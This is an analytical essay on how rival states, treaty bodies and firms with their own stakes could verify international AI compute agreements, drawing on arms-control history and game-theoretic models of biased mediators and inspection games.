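# Verification of international AI agreements by parties with their own stakes

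## What verification involves and why the verifier's interests matter

Verifying an international agreement means finding out whether the parties are keeping it. The practice developed in arms control. Governments would not limit their weapons on a rival's word alone, so they used satellites, seismic stations, declarations of stocks and, late in the Cold War, on-site inspectors. Researchers now ask whether states could verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. If two governments agreed to limit or disclose their most powerful AI projects, each would need to be able to check that the other was complying.

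The verifier checks whether a party is keeping an agreement, and the inspected party is the state or firm whose compliance is in question. For AI agreements, almost everyone able to verify compliance has a stake in the result. The states with the best intelligence services are racing each other in AI, and the firms that know the chips and models best make money from them. An interested verifier gains or loses by what it reports, by what it learns, or by whether the agreement survives. Often it also has a bias, meaning it prefers that one party succeed. Bias is different from dishonesty, since a biased verifier may truthfully report everything it sees, and from incompetence, since a neutral verifier can still search the wrong building.

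### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay from about 2005 on who should judge breaches of arms control treaties, Ifft separates monitoring, verification and enforcement, which people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. Verification is judging whether a party is meeting that obligation, which officials do at the political level. Enforcement is rewarding compliance and penalising non-compliance.

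Different people often do these jobs. Ifft notes that under the bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow, an inspection team could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". A joint commission then discussed the matter in secret, and each government reached its own view of the other's conduct. This arrangement made inspections less confrontational. It also reflected a limit on what inspectors can know, since something seen at one site on one day may make sense only alongside evidence from elsewhere.

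How much doubt to accept is a political judgement, however good the instruments are. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) interprets both numbers as political decisions about how much doubt a government would accept. The talks on a full ban failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

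A breach is also easier to prove than compliance. One undeclared facility can establish a breach, but no number of clean inspections establishes compliance, because the inspectors may have gone to the wrong place or come on the wrong day. Ifft therefore wants international organisations to be careful about certifying compliance, but warns that taking this caution to extremes would make it impossible to settle any compliance question. Even a clear finding of non-compliance may not lead to action. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, but neither had acted by the time Ifft wrote.

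A verifier's interests can compromise verification at any of these stages. A government may withhold a satellite image that would embarrass a friend, or interpret an unclear one harshly because it shows an enemy. Even with proof of a breach, it may decide that a dispute would do more harm than the breach itself.

### The declared-run agreement

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, sketches an agreement between the United States and China that illustrates what a verifier would have to examine. The agreement concerns compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the operations those chips perform. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A data centre is the building that houses the chips and the power, cooling and network links they need.

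Under this declared-run agreement, each country must declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, every training run above a set amount of compute. National law would place this duty on AI laboratories, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing) and operators of large groups of chips, which would all keep tamper-evident records of chip use. The verifier would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with inventories of chips and other evidence. If they did not match, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a site visit demanded at short notice because of a suspicion. Daley assigns verification to a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments, but the governments themselves, an outside state or a firm could do it under the same agreement.

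The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A laboratory clearly breaks the agreement if it trains above the threshold without a declaration, understates the size of a declared run or doctors its logs. Filing a declaration two days late is also a breach, but it is what Ifft calls a technical or unintentional violation, far from the "material breach" that in treaty law defeats an agreement's purpose. A run that a laboratory splits among several firms or countries, so that no single part reaches the threshold, is harder to classify, and Daley leaves open how a verifier should add up the parts.

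The agreement sets no caps, but it gives each side warning of what the other is building. Daley concedes that this appeals only to states that expect the race to continue without a decisive winner. A leading state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign. Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a finished model can gain new abilities when its operator uses more compute on each answer, with no new training run to declare.

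Where a violation happens largely determines who could catch it. At a declared site, both governments know the building and roughly what is in it, and the verifier has to check whether the records are true. This requires access to machines or logs, so the inspected party has to cooperate. At a hidden site, there are no records to compare, and the verifier must first find the place. A state's national technical means matter most for this search. These are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it can use without the inspected party's help.

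There is evidence of both problems. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, recalls that before 1991 Iraq had begun to divert nuclear material at its Tuwaitha facility and had eluded inspectors. On hidden computing, Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports testimony to the US Congress on 3 December 2026 by Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia. At a hearing on alleged smuggling to China, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. Smuggled chips leave a gap in any inventory against which a verifier would test a declaration, though they do not prove that a secret data centre exists.

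### Who could check, and what they have at stake

When the parties to an agreement check each other, with no separate body between them, the arrangement is party-on-party verification, which Chayes describes as the practice of the bilateral Cold War treaties. A treaty body is an organisation that an agreement creates to check compliance with it; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is one. An outside third party is a state, organisation or firm that the agreement does not bind but that helps to check it. For the declared-run agreement, the likely stakes look roughly like this:

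| Verifier | In the dispute | In the technology | In pay or renewed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival party | Its own security depends on the answer | Would profit from the other side's methods | A harsh report may cost it its own right to inspect |
| Treaty body | None by design, though its member states have theirs | Little of its own, though its staff may have national loyalties | Its budget and its entry to sites depend on the members |
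| Allied or outside state | Leans towards a partner, or fears offending either side | May host data centres or make parts for chips | Trade, investment and security ties |
| Private firm | Answers to its home government | May compete with the inspected party or sell to it | Fees and future contracts |

A treaty body has the fewest conflicting interests of the verifiers in the table, and there is a serious case for having it do the verification. Ifft concluded from the fruitless search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that most of the world would believe a respected international body before it believed any single country. Chayes adds that just before the 2003 invasion, the UN inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than US intelligence was. This is only one case, and Chayes notes that those inspectors had wider powers than IAEA inspectors ordinarily have, but it is evidence against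 the idea that the party with the most satellites will have the best answer.

The opposing case is that treaty bodies lack equipment and motivation that a rival state may have. Chayes observes that they seldom have their own satellites and buy time on other people's, so a cheating state that learns when a satellite will pass can stop work until it has gone. Ifft puts the United States far ahead of every other country in such equipment. A rival also has a strong motive to keep looking after a bored official would have stopped. Moving the task to an organisation does not remove suspicion either. Chayes found that it raised new doubts about the organisation's objectivity and competence.

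### Four ways an interested verifier can fail

Any verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by accusing a party that kept the agreement. A stake in the outcome makes one of these errors more likely. Even when the verifier's report is accurate, that stake can also lead the verifier to spy on the party it inspects, or lead others to disbelieve the report.

Suppose that a third country hosts data centres for a Chinese laboratory and has agreed to check them. The laboratory splits one large run among three operators, keeping each under the threshold. The host, which earns good money from the rent, examines each operator's logs, finds them in order and reports three small runs. It tells no lies, but it doesn't ask whether the three runs belong together. Ifft saw a similar reluctance among governments after the Cold War to face inconvenient findings, partly because every available response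 threatened to make things worse. A treaty body can be reluctant too if it fears that a proven breach would end both the agreement and the body itself.

A verifier that wants out of the agreement has the opposite temptation, to report violations too readily. An American agency might notice that a Chinese data centre is drawing much more power and announce a secret training run, when the operator is only serving an existing model to more customers. Ifft recalls that Cold War enthusiasts mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites, and that the resulting press outcry made governments feel pressure to state conclusions before anyone had analysed the data properly. Such mistakes are easy to make with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. Chayes gives the example of the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed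 under President Clinton. A large data centre is at least as ambiguous, since the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

Access is valuable to a rival for reasons unrelated to compliance. An inspector who comes to confirm the size of a declared run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work. Daley argues that even without a visit, summary records may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments when an analyst compares them with power use, hiring and publications, and that the inspected party must also consider what future AI systems could extract from records stored today. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which access that shows compliance can also show an adversary what to steal or attack. The inspected party will naturally want to restrict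 access, but doing so makes inspectors more likely to miss a violation.

Verification can fail even when the verifier does everything right, because other governments may not believe its findings. For example, US intelligence might find a real undeclared cluster of chips in western China, partly from intercepted messages. Washington could not publish the intercepts without revealing how it got them, so it would ask other governments to take its word. If they did nothing, because they remember Iraq and know that Washington would like to see Beijing accused, the violator would escape just as it would with a corrupt inspector. Ifft suggests that a state in this position should direct an international inspectorate to the suspicious site and let it look for itself. He admits that an unexplained tip carries less weight, but expects it to become clear over time whose tips are worth following.

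### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have no agreement of this kind. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would warrant using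 the channel.

Even a channel for reporting incidents needs some checking behind it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, listed three topics for the November talks: a shared grading of risks, rules on what to report and how quickly, and a wider international setting for the talks. It also called for consequences for a side that failed to report. It did not list inspection, although a government could hardly penalise the other for failing to report an incident without some independent way of learning that it had happened.

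It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) tied the dialogue to Shenzhen, where Donald Trump and Xi were to meet. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, after the leaders had met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. News searches up to 4 December found no report that the session took place or produced results. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed it.

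After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As far as the two governments have published them, none of these US-Chinese arrangements gives either side a right to inspect anything.

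In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Technical work on verification can start before there is a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he doubts there will be that much time for AI.

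## Formal models of biased mediators and reporters

Whether a government believes a finding depends partly on what it thinks the verifier would have reported if the facts had been different. If the verifier would have announced a violation either way, the announcement provides no information. Game theorists have studied this problem closely for mediators, who carry information between the two sides of a dispute. Much of their debate responds to Kydd's counterintuitive argument in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who wants only peace, and has no preference between the sides, gives them no reason to believe her.

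Kydd begins with two attempts to persuade a government to back down. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig warned the Argentine junta that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the junta's leader, General Galtieri, dismissed it. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to the messengers' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, so he had reason to give the same warning even if Britain was bluffing. Russia leaned towards Serbia and did not want to frighten it into a needless concession. Kydd also cites a rival account of the Kosovo case by Andrew Stigler, in which Russia was no longer aligned with Milosevic and the threat of invasion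 mattered little.

### Why nobody believes the neutral

The mediator's advice is cheap talk, meaning that she loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot check it. In Kydd's model, a state A holds the object in dispute and would rather keep it than fight. Its opponent B may be resolute, meaning that it would lose little by going to war, or may be bluffing. B knows which is true but A does not, and the mediator has a signal about B that is right more often than wrong. She advises A, A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights.

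A offers more when it thinks B will fight, and a larger offer makes war less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore always tell A that B will fight, even when she has learned that B is bluffing. A can work this out, so it ignores her even when her warning is true.

Now suppose the mediator also wants A to keep as much as possible. If she learns that B is probably bluffing, she wants A to hold firm, even at some risk of war. She would tell A if B were probably bluffing, so A can believe her when she says that B means to fight. This fails if she cares too little about A's share, because she then behaves like a neutral mediator. It also fails if she is what Kydd calls "more royalist than the king" and cares so much about A's share that she hides B's willingness to fight, even where A would concede if it knew the facts.

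A mediator can be honest if her bias lies between two limits. Both limits rise in proportion to what she herself would lose from a war, and the gap between them widens as her information improves. Let ε be the chance that her signal is wrong. Over part of the range that Kydd analyses, her word can move A from no concession to a full one, and his formulas there put the upper limit at ((1 − ε)/ε)² times the lower. This ratio is 2.25 if her signal is right 60% of the time and 16 if it is right 80% of the time.

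Even within these limits, A may not believe the mediator. The right bias makes honest advice possible, but cheap-talk games always have another equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour in which the mediator's messages carry no information and A ignores them.

### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to two kinds of opponent and two possible demands. A and B divide a prize worth 1. War gives A 0.4, a weak B 0.2 and a strong B 0.45, and B is strong with probability 0.4. A can demand 0.8, which only a weak B will accept, or 0.55, which either kind will accept.

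Without advice, demanding 0.8 is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 to A. The lower demand is worth only 0.55, so A demands 0.8, and war follows if B is strong, which has probability 0.4. A neutral mediator makes no difference, even if her signal is right 80% of the time, because she would always report that B is strong. A therefore learns nothing from her and still demands 0.8.

Now suppose a mediator receives the same signal and shares A's preferences, so she has no reason to misreport it. When the signal points to a strong B, the probability that B is strong rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The higher demand is then worth only 0.51, so A settles for 0.55. When the signal points to a weak B, the probability that B is strong falls to 14%, the higher demand is worth 0.74, and A makes it. War now happens only when B is strong but the signal points to a weak B, which has probability 0.4 ×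 0.2 = 0.08.

The mediator's preferences need not match A's exactly. Suppose that A's 0.4 from war is an even chance of winning the whole prize, less 0.1 in losses. A mediator who values the prize for A just as A does will be honest if she would lose between about 0.04 and 1.45 from war, so her losses can be up to about fourteen times A's. But an ally who would lose nothing from war would mislead A. On learning that B is probably strong, she would still value the higher demand at 0.58 and the lower at 0.55, so she would tell A that B is weak.

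In this example, B has no reason to object to a mediator who favours A. A strong B gets 0.45 with or without her. A weak B gets 0.25 instead of 0.2, because the signal sometimes wrongly indicates that B is strong and A lowers its demand. Kydd (2002), in an earlier draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, similarly argued that NATO sought a mediator biased against it in Kosovo because only such a mediator could convince Belgrade that NATO was serious.

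B's attitude to the mediator, however, depends on what A would have done without her advice. If B is strong with probability 0.7, A would have made the lower demand, and there would have been no war. An honest mediator then exposes most weak opponents, whose payoff drops from 0.45 to 0.25. She also creates a 0.14 chance of war, because A now makes the higher demand of some strong opponents that her signal wrongly indicates are weak. In Kydd's draft, either side can veto the mediator, but he expects irresolute parties to accept her anyway if a social norm treats refusal as a sign that they have something to hide. An inspected party that rejects a well-informed verifier would invite the same suspicion.

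### From resolve to compliance

A verifier reports on what a party has done, not on whether it will fight, but the listener can reason about the report in much the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of inspections involve a violation. The verifier's test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm in 10% of inspections where the party has complied. In 2,000 inspections, the test catches 90 of the 100 violations and gives 190 false alarms. A neutral verifier that reports every result faithfully therefore raises 280 alarms, of which 32% are correct.

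A hostile verifier wants the inspected party to look guilty. It reports every alarm the test raises and invents one in half of the cases where the test raises none. A friendly verifier suppresses half of the alarms and never invents one.

| Verifier | Alarms in 2,000 inspections | Chance of guilt after an alarm | Chance of guilt after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 280 | 32% | 0.6% |
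| Hostile | 1,140 | 8% | 0.6% |
| Friendly | 140 | 32% | 3% |

The hostile verifier's alarm tells a listener little, but its clearance is exactly as informative as the neutral verifier's, because it clears a party only when the test detects nothing. The friendly verifier's alarm remains fully informative, but its clearance becomes much less so. A listener who knows a verifier's bias should therefore discount only the reports that match that bias. A treaty body worried about its own survival might behave like the friendly verifier.

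Whether a weak alarm is useful to the listener depends on the cost of following it up. A government that demands a challenge inspection only when it puts the chance of guilt above 20% will act on the friendly verifier's alarms, which flag 45 of the 100 violators, and ignore the hostile verifier's, which flag 95. If follow-up is inexpensive enough that an 8% chance of guilt justifies an inspection, the hostile verifier becomes the more useful of the two, although it takes twelve inspections to find each violator. An agreement with quick and inexpensive follow-up inspections can therefore make good use of accusers that nobody trusts.

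This example fixes how often each verifier lies, whereas the mediators in Kydd's model choose what to say. Kydd draws the same distinction between his model and a 1985 paper by Randall Calvert, whose biased advisers lean one way with set probabilities and are most informative when they speak against their known bias. If the hostile verifier could choose freely and expected people to believe it, it would invent an alarm in every quiet case. An alarm would then leave the chance of guilt at 5%, where it started, and there would be no clearances. So the verifier's bias is predictable in the way the table assumes only if something restrains the verifier, such as a risk of exposure or a wish to be believed next time.

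Kydd's result also suggests that suitable verifiers are scarce. The ideal source favours the listener and knows a lot about the other side, but these qualities seldom go together. Haig could judge British intentions because of his long association with British officials, which was also part of why he favoured them. Beijing would be most likely to believe a report that American laboratories were complying if it came from China's closest partners, but they may have little access to those laboratories.

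### What the critics mean by bias

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam also published a model of mediation in 2003 and concluded that biased mediators are not credible. In their model, the two sides fight a series of battles over territory and disagree about who is likely to win the next one. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, attributes the difference between their conclusion and his largely to definitions. Smith and Stam's mediator who is biased towards a player wants that player to win and does not mind the cost of war. She resembles the reckless ally in the numerical example, whom Kydd's upper limit also rules out. Their mediator who is biased towards peace has no view on the issue and only wants to avoid war. Kydd calls such a mediator neutral, and she is ineffective in both models. Smith and Stam did not consider a mediator who favours one side and also finds war costly, the kind Kydd thinks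 can succeed.

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, seems to contradict Kydd. He found that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones, both in his model and in data on past disputes. But his impartial mediator has a preferred settlement of her own, somewhere between the two on offer. In the numerical example, she might think A should get 0.7. She would then rather see A get 0.8 than 0.55, because 0.8 is closer to her ideal. By Kydd's definition, she is biased towards A. She would advise A honestly, provided that a war would hurt her neither too much nor too little. If she thought A should get 0.6, Rauchhaus would call her equally impartial, but she would urge the concession every time and A would stop listening.

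Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) also challenges his earlier result. It models uncertainty about good faith rather than resolve, which is closer to the problem a verifier faces. Two sides must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Trustworthy types would rather cooperate if the other side does, untrustworthy types would rather exploit it, and each side knows only its own type. The mediator has some evidence about both and tells each one privately whether the other seems trustworthy. In a single round, this fails if the mediator is biased towards either side or wants cooperation whatever the consequences. To succeed, she must care about the issue, favour a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict.

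In the 2005 version of the paper, Kydd calls the quality a mediator needs exploitation aversion, meaning that the mediator would rather see the deal fail than see either side exploit the other. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a country hosting data centres gains 1 if both parties keep an AI agreement and 0 if neither does. It sees signs that one party has a 70% chance of cheating. If the host does not mind cheating, vouching for that party is worth 0.3 to it and warning the other party is worth 0, so it vouches. It would warn the other party only if it stood to lose more than about 0.43 from successful cheating. If the signs instead suggest a 10% chance of cheating, the host will vouch honestly unless it stands to lose more than 9. The host is therefore honest in both cases if its loss would be between about 0.43 and 9. Many countries could fall within that range, but a host that cares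 only about keeping its tenants would not.

Kydd's two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the mediator in the 2003 paper speaks only to A, while the mediator in the later paper has to be honest with both sides. In the later model, a mediator biased towards one player can still tell that player the truth about the other, because she does not want her favourite exploited. The other player cannot trust her, because she would willingly mislead it so that her favourite could exploit it. Under the declared-run agreement, Washington might believe an American ally's report that China was complying, while Beijing would have little reason to believe the same ally's report about the United States. A single verifier that must satisfy both governments therefore needs more balanced preferences than two verifiers that each satisfy one.

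Kydd also considers a mediator whom the parties keep hiring until she vouches for someone who then defects. If she values future work enough, she will be honest despite a moderate preference for one side, though not if that preference is strong enough. He thinks a UN official or a Scandinavian diplomat might have such a reputation for honesty to protect. President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, by contrast, had much to gain from an agreement and little prospect of another negotiation on that scale. A verifier nearing the end of its mandate would be in a similar position.

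A weak point in Kydd's 2003 model is where the mediator gets her information. Kydd assumes that she learns about B from other sources, since B would bluff to her just as it bluffs to A. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, objects that an outsider has no obvious reason to know more than the parties do, and that Haig presumably learned of Britain's resolve from Margaret Thatcher's government. This objection applies fully to a verifier that relies on the inspected party's own records, but has less force for one with satellites or power readings.

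In Salamanca's alternative, a mediator collects a private report from the informed party and gives the other side a recommendation under a rule that both sides know beforehand. The mediator cannot depart from the rule, so her bias affects only which rule she picks. The rule may deliberately make the report less precise. If the other side learns only roughly what the informed party said, it can do less harm with the information, so the informed party has less reason to lie. In an AI agreement, a laboratory might declare its runs more honestly if the rival government saw only whether each was in a permitted range.

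For most combinations of conditions in Salamanca's model, it makes no difference which side the mediator favours. If the informed party is likely to be the type that gains from lying, no mediator helps. If that type is less likely and the clash of interests is mild, a mediator biased towards either side helps. If that type is unlikely but the clash is severe, only a mediator who serves the uninformed side helps, because one who served the informed side would protect it by passing on nothing. A verifier bound by a fixed rule could therefore be useful despite having a stake in the outcome, preferably if it chose the rule to benefit the party that needs the information.

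### Two reporters with opposite interests

A listener who cannot trust any single reporter might consult two who want different things. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), where two fully informed experts advise a decision maker in turn, and the second hears the first's advice. Adding a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, a single exchange does not reveal everything, and getting the whole truth may require a further round of rebuttal.

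The hostile and friendly verifiers from the earlier example show how hearing from opposed verifiers can help a listener, even if each lies as often as before. Suppose that both see the same test result in each of the 2,000 inspections. In 860 cases the hostile verifier clears the inspected party, so the test must not have raised an alarm. In 140 cases the friendly verifier reports an alarm, so the test must have raised one. In the other 1,000, the hostile verifier reports an alarm and the friendly one clears the party, and the chance of guilt remains 5%, as it was before either reported. In half of the inspections, the listener therefore learns everything a neutral verifier would have reported, and in the other half learns nothing.

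Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts already know everything. Verifiers with different sensors may each know something the other doesn't, so it may be worth having two even if they share the same bias. For opposing biases to help, the verifiers' interests must conflict on the matter in question. The American and Chinese governments are rivals, but if both badly wanted an agreement to survive, neither might want to publicise the other's breach. The listener also has to know which way each reporter is biased. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) examines whether experts with private biases would reveal them to a decision maker who has yet to choose which one to consult.

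Opposed reporters may also search harder. *Advocates* (Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, 1999) compares a single investigator who looks into both sides of a question with two advocates who each look into one. It assumes that their rewards depend on the decision, not directly on their effort. A single investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision where it was and earn nothing. If each search has an even chance of finding evidence, she has a 50% chance of tipping the decision whether she searches one side or both, because a second discovery can cancel the first. She has no reason to do the extra work. An advocate does not have this problem, since finding evidence for her own side can only help her.

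Dewatripont and Tirole's argument would help explain why a treaty body's officials might stop looking sooner than a rival government. If a rival were searching for evidence of a secret training run, a data centre's operator would also have a strong reason to document its customers. But advocates may conceal evidence that hurts their side, so the argument is strongest where the opponent can find the same evidence independently.

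### When the listener can check the report

If a reporter can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, a hostile verifier cannot invent an alarm, though it may leave out the innocent explanation. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed such cases in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A decision maker facing one interested party can often learn the whole truth by assuming the worst about anything the party leaves out. To do this, she needs to know what evidence the party should have and what it wants her to believe. She needs less of this knowledge if several parties with sufficiently opposed interests have access to the evidence, because one of them will want to show whatever another would rather hide.

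Suppose laboratories have chip records that nobody can alter, and showing them costs nothing. The laboratory with the smallest training run shows its records to avoid suspicion. Those still silent now look worse on average, so the laboratory with the next smallest run has reason to show its records too, and so on up to the threshold. In the end, only laboratories with an undeclared run above the threshold stay silent, so others can infer from a laboratory's silence that it has one.

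In practice, showing records can harm a laboratory's security, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. Suppose that 5% of laboratories are in breach and all of them refuse, while 10% of the compliant ones refuse for security reasons. A laboratory that refuses then has a 34% chance of being in breach, slightly higher than the chance after an alarm from the neutral verifier. If half of the compliant laboratories refuse for security reasons, the figure falls to about 10%. The easier it is to show compliance without revealing anything else, the more the listener can infer from a refusal.

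Many real reports fall between cheap talk and evidence that cannot be faked. *Influential News and Policy-making* (2021), a study of media outlets that can misreport at a cost, points out that most related models treat lying as either free or impossible. A satellite image of a data centre is harder to fake than a statement about what the building is for, and altered chip logs have to match power bills and network traffic to avoid detection. A verifier with a stake in the outcome may therefore be quite believable about the image but much less so about what it means.

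## Formal models of inspection between rival states

Kydd's mediators report on a dispute that already exists, but a verifier can also affect the behaviour it reports on. A party that expects an inspection may decide not to cheat, and one that fears the inspectors may refuse to let them in. Game theorists have modelled both decisions.

### How often a verifier has to look

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a contest between an inspector and a party that has a legal obligation and may want to break it. The field began with the disarmament problems of the 1960s and, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. Some of the earliest work dealt with the dispute in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s over how many inspections to allow. *Why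 a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) describes the dilemma that Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied at the time: an inspector who uses one of a fixed number of visits to investigate a suspicious tremor has fewer left to deter a later test.

In the simplest model, a laboratory decides whether to make an undeclared training run. It gains g if nobody finds out and loses p if the verifier catches it. The verifier inspects with probability q, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d. The laboratory's average payoff from cheating is (1 − qd)g − qdp, which is zero or less when q is at least g/(d(g + p)). With g = 1, p = 4 and d = 0.8, a 25% chance of inspection is enough to deter it.

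Inspectors control only part of this calculation. If the other government would respond weakly to a proven breach, so that p is only 1, the chance of inspection has to rise to 62.5%. If instead the laboratory splits its run so that an inspection detects it only 30% of the time, the chance of inspection has to be 67%, and if d falls below 20%, even constant inspection will not deter the laboratory. Daley points out that finding a prohibited run after the laboratory has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, so d should count only detections that come early enough for someone to respond.

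The verifier also needs a reason to keep inspecting. Suppose that each inspection costs it 0.1 and that catching a real violation is worth 1. If the laboratory never cheats, inspections find nothing and the verifier would rather stop, which gives the laboratory a reason to cheat again. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the laboratory ends up cheating 12.5% of the time, just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. If catching a real violation is worth 5 to the verifier, the laboratory cheats only 2.5% of the time. This strengthens the case for using a rival as the verifier.

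A treaty body could do better still if its rules fixed the rate of inspection beforehand. A rate slightly above 25% would then deter the laboratory every time, whether or not the inspectors expected to find anything. Maschler's papers showed the advantage of such an open commitment. O'Neill is more doubtful about commitments to accuse, since a government that had promised to act on weak evidence would often prefer to stay silent and keep the treaty when such evidence appeared.

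### Verifiers who want a particular answer

A verifier that would rather not find a violation weakens deterrence even if it carries out every inspection. If it reports only half of what it detects, the effective detection rate falls to 40%, and the necessary chance of inspection doubles to 50%. If it reports less than a quarter, even certain inspection will not deter the laboratory. The verifier also has little reason to search well, so d itself probably falls.

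A bias toward accusation also does damage, though less obviously. Suppose that the verifier accuses the laboratory after half of the inspections that find nothing. Cheaters are accused more often, but so are laboratories that comply, so compliance protects them less. The chance of inspection needed to make compliance the better choice rises from 25% to 40%. At that rate a compliant laboratory can expect to lose 0.8 from false accusations, nearly as much as a successful cheater gains, and its government may decide that the agreement is not worth keeping. If the verifier accuses after every inspection, no rate of inspection makes compliance the better choice. O'Neill similarly notes that if a system is measured only by the share of violations it detects, a government could get a perfect score by declaring a violation on any evidence at all, but the treaty would collapse.

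### Why better tests can leave more doubt

Reagan administration officials objected in the 1980s to verification arrangements that left them unsure whether the Soviet Union was complying. Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1981 that the government would seek provisions that minimized ambiguous situations. O'Neill thinks this was the wrong aim, because a better verification system can leave a government less certain what a suspicious reading means.

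In his model, the inspected party knows how much it would gain by cheating, but the verifier knows only the range of possible gains. The party cheats if its gain is above some cutoff. The verifier then sees the result of a test and decides whether to accuse. O'Neill solves for strategies that neither side would want to change, and compares two tests:

| | Weaker test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
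| Signals guilt when there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt when there is none | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of guilt after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of guilt after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

The better test deters most parties from cheating. When it indicates cheating, the verifier has to weigh good evidence against its well-founded belief that cheating is rare, and in this case the two exactly balance. With the weaker test, the verifier already expects cheating about half the time, so even poor evidence makes it lean towards a finding of guilt. The better test raises the verifier's average payoff from 0.73 to 0.89.

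This result depends on the inspected party knowing that the test has improved. If the improvement were secret and the party still cheated 53% of the time, a guilty signal would mean a 90% chance of guilt. A government that conceals its best sensors may therefore get clearer evidence of violations, but disclosing the sensors could have deterred them. O'Neill's numbers show a possible outcome rather than a general rule, since a perfect test would leave no doubt.

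In his second example, a new test catches 46% of violations instead of 44% and halves false alarms from 20% to 10%, yet cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. The verifier uses the new test's precision to accuse more cautiously, and the other side knows this, so it cheats more often. Both sides still prefer the new test because false accusations hurt them both.

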